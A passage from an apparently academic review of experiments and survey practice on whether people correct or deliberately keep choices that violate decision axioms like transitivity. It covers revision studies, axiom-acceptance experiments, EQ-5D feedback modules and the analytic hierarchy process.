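Pointing out a conflict helps respondents understand it, but also hints at the answer the researchers might want. Researchers can instead let people revisit their choices without commenting on them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the resulting improvement is a plausible lower bound on how far people would accept the rules after thinking harder.

*Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (Breig and Feldman, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants choose gambles by moving a slider that trades a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. They face 25 such trade-offs twice and can then revise 36 of their 50 choices, sometimes with a reminder of what they chose before. Nobody tells them that their answers conflict, but those shown both of their earlier choices for the same trade-off can notice a difference themselves.

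Breig and Feldman call a choice a mistake if the person would later revise it when offered the chance. That definition is very broad, because the choice doesn't have to break a rule. In a pilot with 33 people, a reminder made a revision 24 percentage points less likely. Part of the reason may be that people without a reminder rarely put the slider back in exactly the same place. Under their definition, each small shift counts as correcting a mistake.

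They also used the pilot to estimate whether revised choices served people's own tastes better. With tastes estimated from the revised choices, revision brought people 2.3 percentage points closer to the best result they could have achieved. That measure might favour the revised choices, but with tastes estimated from the original choices, revision still brought them 1.0 point closer. The gains are small and come from a few people, but it is encouraging that revision helped even on the second measure.

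The finished study appeared in 2024. Benjamin and colleagues, citing an earlier draft, report that revisions raised average consistency with expected utility from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect. This closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect consistency, although participants could not revise all their choices. Simply repeating the questions also helps. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose from the same menus five times. By the fifth time, most people's choices fit a ranking of the options or would have with one change, but a sizeable minority's choices still did not fit one exactly.

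Other researchers prompt people to think by changing how they present the question. Benjamin and colleagues review two studies of risky choices described in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risky option fell between the shares for the separate descriptions. James Druckman, one of the researchers, treats the combined version as a measure of people's unadulterated preferences. Barbara McNeil and her co-authors hold that if someone decides differently under different descriptions, the data are not enough to infer what that person really prefers. Their caution seems right. Neither study recorded the same person's choices under each description, so the in-between result does not show which description any individual would side with.

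Benjamin and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing. This eliminated the effect of the description in one experiment and reduced it in three others. However, explaining their reasoning can make people worse at tasks that rely on non-verbal thinking, so the more consistent answers are not necessarily better.

Revision can also help with multiple price lists, in which people choose between a safe and a risky option on each row while the terms gradually change. A consistent person switches from one column to the other at most once. Someone less consistent might take $9 over a gamble and then take the gamble over $10. Since $10 is better than $9, these choices form a cycle like the earlier one with $14 and $16. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, found that a "nudge" reduced multiple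 switching and improved the quality of decisions. Benjamin and colleagues describe the procedure as letting participants revise their answers to remove such reversals. Participants still have to decide where to switch, even though the order of the sums is not in dispute.

### When there is a right answer

None of these experiments can check a revised preference against the truth. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, could check revised choices because their task had a correct answer. Participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol as cheaply as possible from offers that showed a quantity and a price but not the price per litre. They had 20 seconds for each set of offers and could change their choice at any time. The computer then picked one of those seconds at random and paid them for the choice they held at that moment, so it was worth choosing early and correcting the choice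 later.

Some sets included a decoy, an offer that was clearly worse than one of the others. A decoy tends to make the offer it resembles more popular, although it should make no difference. In the first experiment, with 111 people, the lead of the offer resembling the decoy peaked at about 25 percentage points, after adjusting for price. By the end of the 20 seconds the lead had almost disappeared, mainly because people revised their choices. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the lead fell to about a third of its peak.

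These revisions brought people closer to the right answer without anyone pointing out an error. However, the payment rule encouraged hasty first choices, which exaggerates how much a second look would improve an ordinary survey answer. The decoy's effect also persisted when the two main offers cost the same per litre, where further calculation gave people no reason to abandon the favoured offer. Similarly, when people value two options equally or cannot compare them, more time may not stop the researcher's presentation from influencing their choice.

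### People who want to give different answers

Some people give conflicting answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) repeatedly asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between the same gambles. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Errors or shifting tastes could explain those changes, but 71 percent still gave different answers at least once when Agranov and Ortoleva told them that each question would be asked three times in a row.

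The students varied their answers almost exclusively when neither gamble was clearly better. In one such question, they chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a gamble that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens with equal probability. Students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin toss decide for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 percent of those who had changed their answers when the same question was repeated consecutively said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

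Hedging makes sense here because Agranov and Ortoleva paid the students for one randomly chosen round. A student who picked the first gamble twice and the second once had in effect chosen a two-to-one mixture of the gambles. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer a mixture to both of its components. But in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose mixtures directly and found that many preferred them in ways the theory rules out.

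In interpreting their results, Agranov and Ortoleva assume that people's tastes do not change between a question and its immediate repeat. They acknowledge that if tastes can shift that quickly, their test cannot distinguish shifting tastes from deliberate mixing. Deliberate mixing also does not explain everyone's behaviour, since 23 percent of students varied their answers only when the repeats were far apart, which is the pattern expected from ordinary error.

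Someone who wants an even mixture of each pair of A, B and C will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, just like someone who is indifferent. An analyst who repairs the cycle replaces three deliberate mixtures with a ranking, as does an interviewer who asks for one. Breig and Feldman's design largely avoids this problem because a revised choice replaces the earlier one for payment, so respondents can't use the two to hedge. Benjamin and colleagues' students had little reason to hedge, since their answers did not affect their pay. In surveys where answers have real consequences, a form could offer a coin toss for a small fee alongside each pair. Respondents who are merely indifferent should decline it, while those who want a mixture may pay.

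## Experiments that ask people whether they accept the rule

Students in Benjamin and colleagues' study who kept two conflicting answers may have rejected the rule those answers broke, misunderstood it or lost interest. Nobody had asked them whether they accepted the rule. Other researchers have asked people this, at first by arguing with them about an axiom and more recently by offering to make their choices for them according to the axiom.

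### Arguing for and against an axiom

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) gave people choices in which they were likely to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. According to Bayle and colleagues, this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But the samples were small, little or no money depended on the answers, and the experimenter often guided the revision. Someone who discusses an answer face to face with an expert in decision theory may change it out of politeness.

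In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments to test whether people accept the sure-thing principle, Savage's rule that a choice should not depend on outcomes that are the same whichever option a person picks. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices like Allais's, read an argument against their choices, and then chose again. Few of those who had broken the rule changed their minds.

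Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 participants and real money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then made the same two choices again:

| First answers | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 people followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
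| 60 people broke it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The share of people who broke the principle was about 41 percent both before and after reading, and Humphrey and Kruse reported in 2025 that such violations had again persisted. But the 41 percent rate held steady only because many people were persuaded in each direction. Savage's argument persuaded 53 percent of the people who read it, and Allais's persuaded 36 percent (31 of 87). Two more of the 87 also went on to break the principle, but in the direction that Allais had not defended. If everyone else had kept their answers, an interviewer who offered only Savage's argument would have ended up with 28 violations, and one who offered only Allais's would have ended up with 93.

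The arguments also changed how people violated the principle. At first, people broke it in both possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern Allais had defended. However, 33 of the 61 violators had never read the case for the principle, so only the other 28 come close to being intentional violators by Gilboa's test.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge an axiom in general before anyone pointed out that they had broken it. If a conflict then appeared, it would be between two of the participant's own decisions rather than between the participant and an expert. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

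1. They saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether it should choose for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. Under transitivity, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had adapted from experiments where people often broke the axioms.
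3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they saw both on one screen. They could drop the rule, change any of the choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

A dice roll at the end determined which one decision counted for payment, so participants had a reason to reject any rule that might lead to a bad choice for them.

Six of the rules were axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, they were:

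- **Dominance:** take the gamble that offers a better chance of reaching every amount.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** an option picked from three should still win when one of the others is missing.
- **Branch independence:** changing an outcome that both gambles share should not reverse the choice.
- **Consistency:** choose the same way when the same question comes up again.

The last four columns below give the percentage of violations that participants handled in each way. "Other" covers violations where participants changed their choices without removing the conflict, or changed their choices and also dropped the rule.

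| Rule | Accepted by | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
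| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Six reversed axioms | 11% | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

People who accepted an axiom were no better at following it than people who preferred to choose for themselves. Those who accepted it broke it in 30 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 24 percent for the others. Of those who accepted transitivity, 43 percent broke it at least once.

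Nielsen and Rehbeck count a conflict as a mistake whether the person resolves it by changing the choices or by dropping the axiom. In the second case, they regard accepting the axiom as the mistake. But under the definition given at the outset, someone who drops the axiom and keeps the choices has violated it intentionally. By that definition, the results are 47 percent mistakes and 13 percent intentional violations.

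The 37 percent of conflicts that participants left unresolved fit neither description, because participants kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Fatigue may explain some of these. Participants left 31 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 40 percent of their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves. They accepted more rules, faced more conflicts, and left 33 percent of their first conflicts and 65 percent of their last unresolved.

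### Testing for blind agreement

The last row of the table shows the "control" axioms, each of which reverses the conclusion of a real one. Under the reversed version of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C gets C rather than A. Participants who accepted rules to please the experimenter, or to avoid making a decision, should have accepted these too, but on average only 11 percent of participants accepted each control axiom. The remaining six rules were meaningless fillers that made it harder to spot the pairs of real and reversed axioms.

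At the revision stage, when people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom by changing one or the other, they changed their choices 79 percent of the time. When the rule was a reversed axiom, used as a control, they changed their choices only 36 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that people weren't accepting whatever appeared on the screen. They may still have wanted to look sensible, since a participant can easily tell which version of transitivity is the approved answer. Seeing an absurd rule might even make the real one more attractive.

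Nielsen and Rehbeck got a less reassuring result from a shorter online study of the independence axiom with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit the control, a reversed version of the axiom, at the same rate. The study also included a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it. Participants with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36 against 17 percent). Among those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. If careful thought alone led people to revise towards an axiom, one would expect the opposite pattern.

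### Which cycles people corrected

The 66 percent correction rate for transitivity may be weaker evidence that people want their cycles repaired than it seems, because most of these cycles did not involve three gambles. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 32 of the 41 violations came from a price list, in which participants compared one gamble (a 25 percent chance of $5 and a 75 percent chance of $25) with six sure amounts from $14 to $16.50, each on a separate screen. A participant who chose the gamble over $16 but $14.50 over the gamble, for example, violated transitivity.

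Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 22 of those 32 cases and never simply dropped it. The other nine violations came from two sets of three gambles. In those, participants changed their choices five times, dropped transitivity twice and left the conflict unresolved twice.

So the high correction rate comes mostly from people who were unsure what one gamble was worth and never doubted that more money is better. They could accept transitivity without giving up anything they cared about. The rate is weak evidence about someone who has a separate reason for each of three answers, like the academic who weighs rank against pay.

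### The result axiom by axiom

Bayle and colleagues reproduced the original figures from Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and then analysed the data differently. The original analysis had treated each violation as a separate observation, which gave extra weight to people with many violations and to axioms with many questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each person and axiom, the share of violations the person had removed by changing choices, and compared it with the share for the reversed axioms.

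Across all six axioms, people still made more corrections in favour of the real axioms. When Bayle and colleagues analysed each axiom separately, the difference remained only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Failing this test doesn't show that people reject an axiom. Participants corrected 79 percent of their consistency violations, the highest rate of all. But only 5 percent had accepted the reversed version, so there was little to compare. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that testing consistency requires a larger sample.

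The comparison for transitivity has a different problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not explain to participants how to make a price list completely intransitive, so they left the price list out when they asked people to reconcile their choices with the reversed axiom. The analysis therefore mainly compares corrections to a price list with corrections to sets of three gambles. People may have corrected the price list more readily because it was easier to fix.

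Bayle and colleagues suggest that people violate independence because they reject the axiom, and that they fail to correct violations of the harder axioms because they do not see how those axioms apply. Only the first explanation would make the violations intentional, and the table above gives it limited support. People dropped independence in 16 percent of conflicts, but in 47 percent they kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

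In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans. They tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because too few people had accepted and then broken the reversed version of transitivity for a useful comparison. The main result held, with people changing their choices to remove an average of 21 percent of their violations of the real axiom, compared with 7 percent for the reversed one.

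The correction rate was much lower online than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives about 71 percent. Of the online participants, 51 percent also accepted the reversed axiom, so many of them may not have read or understood the rules. The evidence on transitivity still comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's original experiments.

### When people can keep a cycle and reject the axiom

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspect that the original experiment overstated support for the axioms. They point to its absurd alternatives and to Humphrey and Kruse's objection that the analysis left out everyone who had rejected an axiom, the people most likely to break it on purpose.

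Herweg and colleagues' own main analysis covers 237 participants at the University of Bonn and four axioms: transitivity, dominance, consistency and branch independence. Participants again decided whether each axiom should determine their choices, but saw no reversed versions. The researchers illustrated each axiom with an example about ice cream. They called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow anything called a rule.

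They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one of their two tests of transitivity, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100 that determined what all three gambles paid (the labels here match the earlier cycle):

| Gamble | 1–32 | 33–56 | 57–80 | 81–100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 | €8.00 |
| B | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 | €8.88 |
| C | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 | €9.28 |

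Someone who hates missing out might choose A over B, to avoid getting €2 when A would have paid €10. They might choose B over C, to avoid getting €6 when B would have paid €15. And they might choose C over A, to avoid getting €10 when C would have paid €20. These choices form a cycle, and each one avoids the larger possible regret.

Every participant then reviewed all the choices relevant to an axiom together, including those that already agreed with it. The screen showed them what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, but did not label their choices inconsistent. They could change their choices, their decision about the assistant, or both.

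Herweg and colleagues classified a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person accepted the axiom and no longer broke it, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and still broke it. They classified any other combination as unclear.

For transitivity, 68 percent of participants accepted the axiom at the start, and 28 percent broke it in at least one of the two tests. The published percentages imply that 67 people broke it, 30 intentionally and 11 by mistake, while the other 26 cases were unclear. Across all four axioms, about 70 percent of the clear violations were intentional, ranging from 45 percent for dominance to 91 percent for branch independence.

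By the same calculation, 26 people never broke an axiom, 26 made only mistakes and 55 made only intentional violations. The other 130, more than half, had at least one unclear result or a mixture of mistakes and intentional violations.

### How deliberate were the intentional violations?

In one respect, the definitions favour classifying violations as intentional. Participants counted as having made a mistake only if they went back and changed a choice, but those who had rejected the axiom at the start and then formed a cycle could count as intentional violators by clicking through the revision screens without changing anything.

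Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their results. They note that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29 percent of the intentional violations but in only 3 percent of the mistakes. Those 29 percent are convincing, since the participants had accepted the axiom and then rejected it after seeing their choices. In the other 71 percent, they had rejected it from the start.

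A participant can also turn down a choice assistant without rejecting its logic. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite evidence that people generally dislike having choices made for them, and point out that someone who agrees with a rule may expect to follow it without help. A participant could therefore accept transitivity, decline the assistant, form a cycle by accident and overlook it later. Under the definitions, this would be an intentional violation. A follow-up question such as "Do you think your three choices should fit a ranking?" would help to distinguish such participants from those who reject the rule.

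### Why the results for transitivity differ

The two experiments give almost opposite answers. Of the clear transitivity violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, people changed their choices in 27 and dropped the axiom in 2, so about 7 percent were intentional. In Bonn, the figure was 73 percent. The comparison is rough, because one team counted violations and the other counted people, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. The designs differed in many ways, and Herweg and colleagues tested only two of the differences separately:

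| Difference | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | Only those who had accepted the axiom | Everyone | Yes |
| Display of the gambles | Prizes and chances | Also which prizes occur together | Yes |
| Transitivity questions | Two sets of three gambles and a price list | Two sets of three gambles chosen to evoke regret | No |
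| Reversed axioms | Included | Left out | No |
| Answers open to revision | Conflicting answers, one conflict at a time | All relevant answers, grouped by axiom | No |
| Wording | "Rules" and "inconsistent" choices | "Choice assistants" and a plain reminder | No |

The results depended heavily on who was included. When Herweg and colleagues dropped everyone who had rejected transitivity at the start, the share of intentional violations fell from 73 to about 43 percent, making them roughly as common as mistakes. Humphrey and Kruse's objection was therefore justified. But the full sample also includes people who merely wanted to choose for themselves, so the true share of deliberate violators could be below 73 percent.

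The price list probably accounts for part of the remaining gap between 43 and 7 percent. Without the price list, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices five times and dropped transitivity twice, so 2 of 7 clear violations were intentional. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but 2 in 7 is closer to the Bonn result than 2 in 29.

Both teams adapted their sets of three gambles from the same 1991 experiment on regret by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's versions, the highest average payoff exceeded the next highest by $3.60 in one set and $1.95 in the other, compared with only €0.40 in the Bonn example above. Few people will form a cycle when one option is clearly better, and those who do are more likely to have made a mistake.

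To test whether the display explained the disagreement, Herweg and colleagues showed their gambles to 112 other people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which does not show which prizes occur together. Of the clear violations of transitivity, 83 percent were still intentional, so they concluded that the display was not the explanation.

The same test casts doubt on regret as the reason for the cycles. People who could not see which prizes occurred together could not compare what they would win with what they would miss, yet the share who broke transitivity rose from 28 to 45 percent. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would form at least one cycle in two sets of three gambles 44 percent of the time. The match may be a coincidence, but it means the number of violations is not evidence of a settled preference for cycling. The direction of the cycles would be more informative, because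 regret should produce cycles mainly in one direction, while coin tossing would produce both directions equally often.

The results on dominance also call for caution, because each team picked questions that were likely to produce the kind of violation it found. In the main experiment, 52 percent of people violated dominance at least once, and 45 percent of the clear violations were intentional. Nobody violated it in the simpler format, which made the better gamble easy to see. Some people in the main experiment may have wanted to avoid regret, but others may have missed that one gamble dominated the other, both when they chose and when they reviewed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions had the opposite bias. Herweg and colleagues compare them to optical illusions, because reading the two gambles line by line makes the worse one look better.

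Nobody has tested the separate effects of the reversed axioms, the wording or the grouped revisions. Any of them could help explain why 83 percent accepted transitivity in Ohio and 68 percent in Bonn, as could the difference in language and country. Researchers could test each feature's effect by giving everyone the same gambles and randomly varying one feature at a time.

They could also let participants say that they find the options equally good or cannot compare them, which neither experiment did. Without those answers, a participant with no preference among A, B and C who removed the cycle and accepted transitivity would count as having made a mistake. One who declined the assistant and left the cycle in place would count as an intentional violator.

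## What survey researchers and decision analysts do in practice

The researchers in Ohio and Bonn chose gambles to elicit contradictory answers. Survey researchers and decision analysts try to avoid contradictions but still get some, and must deal with them before reporting a result. Some let respondents strike out their own answers, while others exclude respondents who contradict themselves or compute a compromise between the conflicting answers.

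### How often ordinary answers conflict

People rarely contradict themselves when they compare things they know well. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026), 3,510 American professors listed journals and other venues where they would like to publish, then chose between them in pairs, making 46 comparisons each on average. Only 3.3 percent of the comparisons conflicted with the ranking the researchers fitted to that person's choices, and 55.7 percent of the professors had no conflicts. The conflicts mostly involved venues low on a person's list, where preferences are probably less settled. The true rate of conflict could be lower, because the researchers' algorithm does not look for the ranking with the fewest conflicts, or higher, because most professors did not compare every pair on their list.

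A person can avoid cycles and still change their ranking from one set of questions to the next. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets*, asked members of an Israeli internet panel for their ideal division of a public budget. In one poll, 76 people then compared three lopsided budgets in pairs, and did the same for three more sets that blended those budgets with the person's own ideal in different proportions. Sixty-nine people had no cycle in any of the four sets, compared with about 24 expected if everyone had answered at random. But only 26 ranked the budgets in the same order every time. This need not be a mistake, since someone may care about different things when all the budgets are close to their ideal. An analyst who saw only one set would have no reason to suspect that the ranking would change.

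Those 76 people had also passed attention checks. Across all the polls, 37 percent of responses failed the checks according to the paper's main text, but 48 percent according to its abstract. Cycles are probably more common in unscreened data.

### Letting respondents strike out answers

The EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels per dimension, giving 3,125 possible health states. Health economists ask members of the public to value a sample of these states and use the results to judge whether treatments are worth their cost.

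Respondents value a health state by trading time for health. Someone who finds ten years in a state as good as six years in full health gives that state a value of 0.6. Full health has a value of 1 and death 0, and a variant of the task allows values down to −1 for states that seem worse than death. Each respondent values ten states. An answer is inconsistent if it values one state above another that is better on at least one dimension and no worse on the rest. Analysts can detect inconsistency without knowing anyone's tastes, just as they can assume that everyone prefers $16 to $14.

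Such inconsistencies were common in the first national studies of the five-level version. At least a fifth of respondents gave some milder state a lower value than the worst state, which has extreme problems on every dimension. The EuroQol Group, which runs the EQ-5D, responded with better interviewer checks, practice questions and a "feedback module". After the ten valuations, the module lists the states in the order that the respondent's answers imply. Respondents can flag any answer that seems out of place, and the analysts then drop it. This is only partial self-revision, because respondents cannot replace a flagged answer and the analysts' model fills the gap.

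*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) tested the module on 100 people in Germany, 40 of whom flagged at least one answer. *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2017) used it with 1,014 people in Hong Kong. The table adds results from *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module* (2018), which covers the Netherlands and a smaller Hong Kong sample, and from the national studies *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* and *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan*.

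| Sample | Respondents with inconsistencies before flagging | After flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 13% | 6% |
| Netherlands | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Hong Kong, smaller sample | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Hong Kong, larger sample | 28% | 19% |
| Sweden (people with one inconsistency) | 17% | 7% |
| Jordan (older, three-level version) | 9% | 7% |

The share of answers that respondents flagged ranged from 3.2 percent in Jordan to 11.6 percent in the Philippines, according to *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines*.

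Some of the improvement is automatic, because deleting an answer can remove a conflict but can't create one. If the German respondents had flagged the same 6.7 percent of answers at random, they would have removed about 13 percent of the conflicting pairs. The share of people with an inconsistency actually fell by more than half, so respondents were mostly finding real problems.

In the Hong Kong data, Wong and colleagues write, 84 percent of the people who had an inconsistency and flagged something removed the problem. But the counts in their table give 92 out of 147, or 63 percent. Another 140 people had inconsistencies and flagged nothing, so the module resolved the inconsistencies of about a third of the people who had them.

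The same table provides a rough placebo test. Of the 727 people whose answers contained no logical inconsistency, 193 (27 percent) still flagged at least one answer, compared with 51 percent of those with an inconsistency. The 193 may have noticed problems that no logical check could find, such as having ranked severe pain above severe depression when they feared pain more. Or they may have flagged an answer because the interviewer seemed to expect it. Letting people give a new answer, and asking for it again a week later, would help to separate these explanations.

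Flagging barely changed the health values. Ludwig and colleagues found no significant effect on average values. In Hong Kong, the estimated value of the worst state fell from −0.803 to −0.864, while the other estimates changed little. Curing someone in that state for a year would then be worth 1.86 years of full health instead of 1.80, about 3 percent more. The model also fitted slightly better without the flagged answers, but that is weak evidence of better values, because removing odd answers tends to improve the fit whether or not they were mistakes.

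In Hong Kong, 41 percent of people with a post-secondary education used the module to flag an answer, compared with 25 percent of those with primary schooling or less. People who had been seriously ill themselves were also less likely to flag an answer than others (25 against 37 percent). Age may explain part of both gaps, since younger people flagged more. Even so, analysts who rely on self-revision should check which respondents' answers remain uncorrected.

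Some researchers follow the module with a repair of their own. In *EQ-5D-5L: a value set for Romania*, the analysts excluded respondents who still had an inconsistency involving the worst state after seeing the feedback. This is easier to defend than excluding them immediately, because they had a chance to notice the problem. But some may not have read the feedback carefully. German interviewers reported having to press some people to review the list, and an online survey has no interviewer to do this. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, 41.3 percent of online respondents failed to give the worst state the lowest value, compared with 12.2 percent of those who spoke to an interviewer.

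### Deleting respondents

Health economists also run discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, such as the benefits and risks of a medical device. The analyst uses these choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. Many surveys include a dominance test, where one option is at least as good as the others in every respect, or repeat an earlier question to see whether the answer changes. Some researchers delete all the responses of anyone who fails, which is a drastic form of analyst repair because it discards sensible answers along with the suspicious one.

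In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (2006), Lancsar and Louviere argue that some answers only look irrational, so deleting them may remove valid preferences. Deletion may also leave a sample that no longer represents the population, and it makes the estimates less precise. They would often keep the answers instead, because analysts' models already allow for random variation in choices. That works for occasional slips, but a model that treats errors as random will still give the wrong weights if many respondents misread a feature in the same way.

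People's explanations of their choices support the first objection. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle had respondents think aloud as they chose, and found that some who failed the standard tests gave rational reasons for their choices. Someone might reject the cheaper of two otherwise identical treatments because they suspect that a low price means poor quality. Many survey researchers also ask for explanations after the choices, but they seldom use them to correct answers. According to Pearce, in *How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments*, researchers analyse an average of 37 percent of such questions. When they use the results, they usually do so to exclude respondents or interpret the overall findings.

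Dominance and repetition tests are also poor at identifying careless respondents. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, compared these tests with a statistical measure of how well a fitted model predicts each respondent's choices. The tests did considerably worse in all but one scenario. The statistical measure needs no extra questions, but it can make people with unusual but firm preferences look careless if the model doesn't allow for those preferences.

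The effect of deleting respondents who fail a consistency test depends on who fails and what the results are for. In *Preferences for public long-term care insurance among middle-aged and elderly residents*, researchers in China's Hubei province dropped the 25 of 390 respondents who failed such a test, and every statistically significant feature remained significant. This is a lenient check, because an estimate can change a lot without losing significance, and removing 6 percent of a sample seldom changes much.

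Some time trade-off studies exclude respondents whose answers look unreliable. *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* excluded people who gave rushed, uniform or illogical answers, which cut the sample from 1,020 to 738. In *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, researchers tried seven exclusion rules. Average health values were highest when they dropped people who had not rated pain as the least severe state, and lowest when they also dropped people who had rushed the survey or valued all the states equally. The order of the states followed the same pattern under every rule. An analyst who only wants to rank the states can therefore worry less about exclusions than one who has to calculate whether a drug is worth its price.

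### Telling people, or just asking again

Researchers could tell respondents that they have failed a dominance test instead of excluding them from the data. *Guidance or Misdirection* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) reports a randomised test of this with 626 heart failure patients. In a training question, patients chose between no device and two implantable devices that had risks but no benefits. More than half (340) chose a device. The survey software showed a random half of them a message that the device offered no improvement and carried a risk of death or complications, and let them choose again.

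Of the 170 patients who received this message, 71 percent still chose a device. The researchers had expected otherwise because in six pilot interviews, three people had picked a device and all three called it a mistake when questioned. Those three may have understood the question better with the interviewer's help, or may have wanted to agree with the interviewer. The online patients may not have read the message carefully, or may have preferred any treatment to none. Deleting all 340 would have removed over half the sample, and probably the patients most inclined to accept a device.

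The message also affected later questions, in which the devices did have benefits. The predicted chance of choosing no device rose from 9.6 to 18 percent. Genie and colleagues estimate that the consistency of later choices fell by about 25 percent, meaning that a single set of weights explained them less well. The message made no detectable difference to consistency in the largest group, about 63 percent of these patients, but reduced it in a group that was especially sensitive to risk and increased it in a group that disliked devices. Researchers can limit the influence of feedback on later answers by saving it until the end, as the EQ-5D module does.

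Asking again without pointing out a conflict avoids such hints but achieves little. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts rather than preferences in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. In April 2019, 96 people estimated the chance that Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, and answered similar questions about Coca-Cola's chief executive and the tennis player Rafael Nadal. They then estimated how likely the action was to succeed and how likely success would have to be for the person to act. If the estimated chance of success was higher than the chance needed, a consistent forecaster should have put the chance of action above one half. Finally, participants answered the original question again.

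Thirty percent of the participants changed a forecast. Revision made 11 of the 86 inconsistent judgments consistent (12.8 percent) and 7 of the 202 consistent ones inconsistent (3.5 percent), so the number of inconsistent judgments fell only from 86 to 82. Participants had a reason to try, because their pay depended on the accuracy of their forecasts. Gomez and colleagues also calculated forecasts from the component answers. That method can remove the conflicts automatically, but only by assuming that the components are right and the direct forecast is wrong.

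### The analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts often want to know how much more important one criterion is than another. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares criteria two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The car buyer whose ratings of price, speed and looks conflicted would produce this matrix:

| | Price | Speed | Looks |
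|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Looks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The buyer's first two answers, 2 for price against speed and 3 for speed against looks, imply a 6 for price against looks, not a 3. Analysts measure the size of such conflicts with the consistency ratio, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Find the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. It equals the number of criteria, n, if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. With three criteria, λ = 1 + k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3), where k is the implied answer divided by the actual one. Here k = 6/3 = 2, so λ ≈ 3.054.
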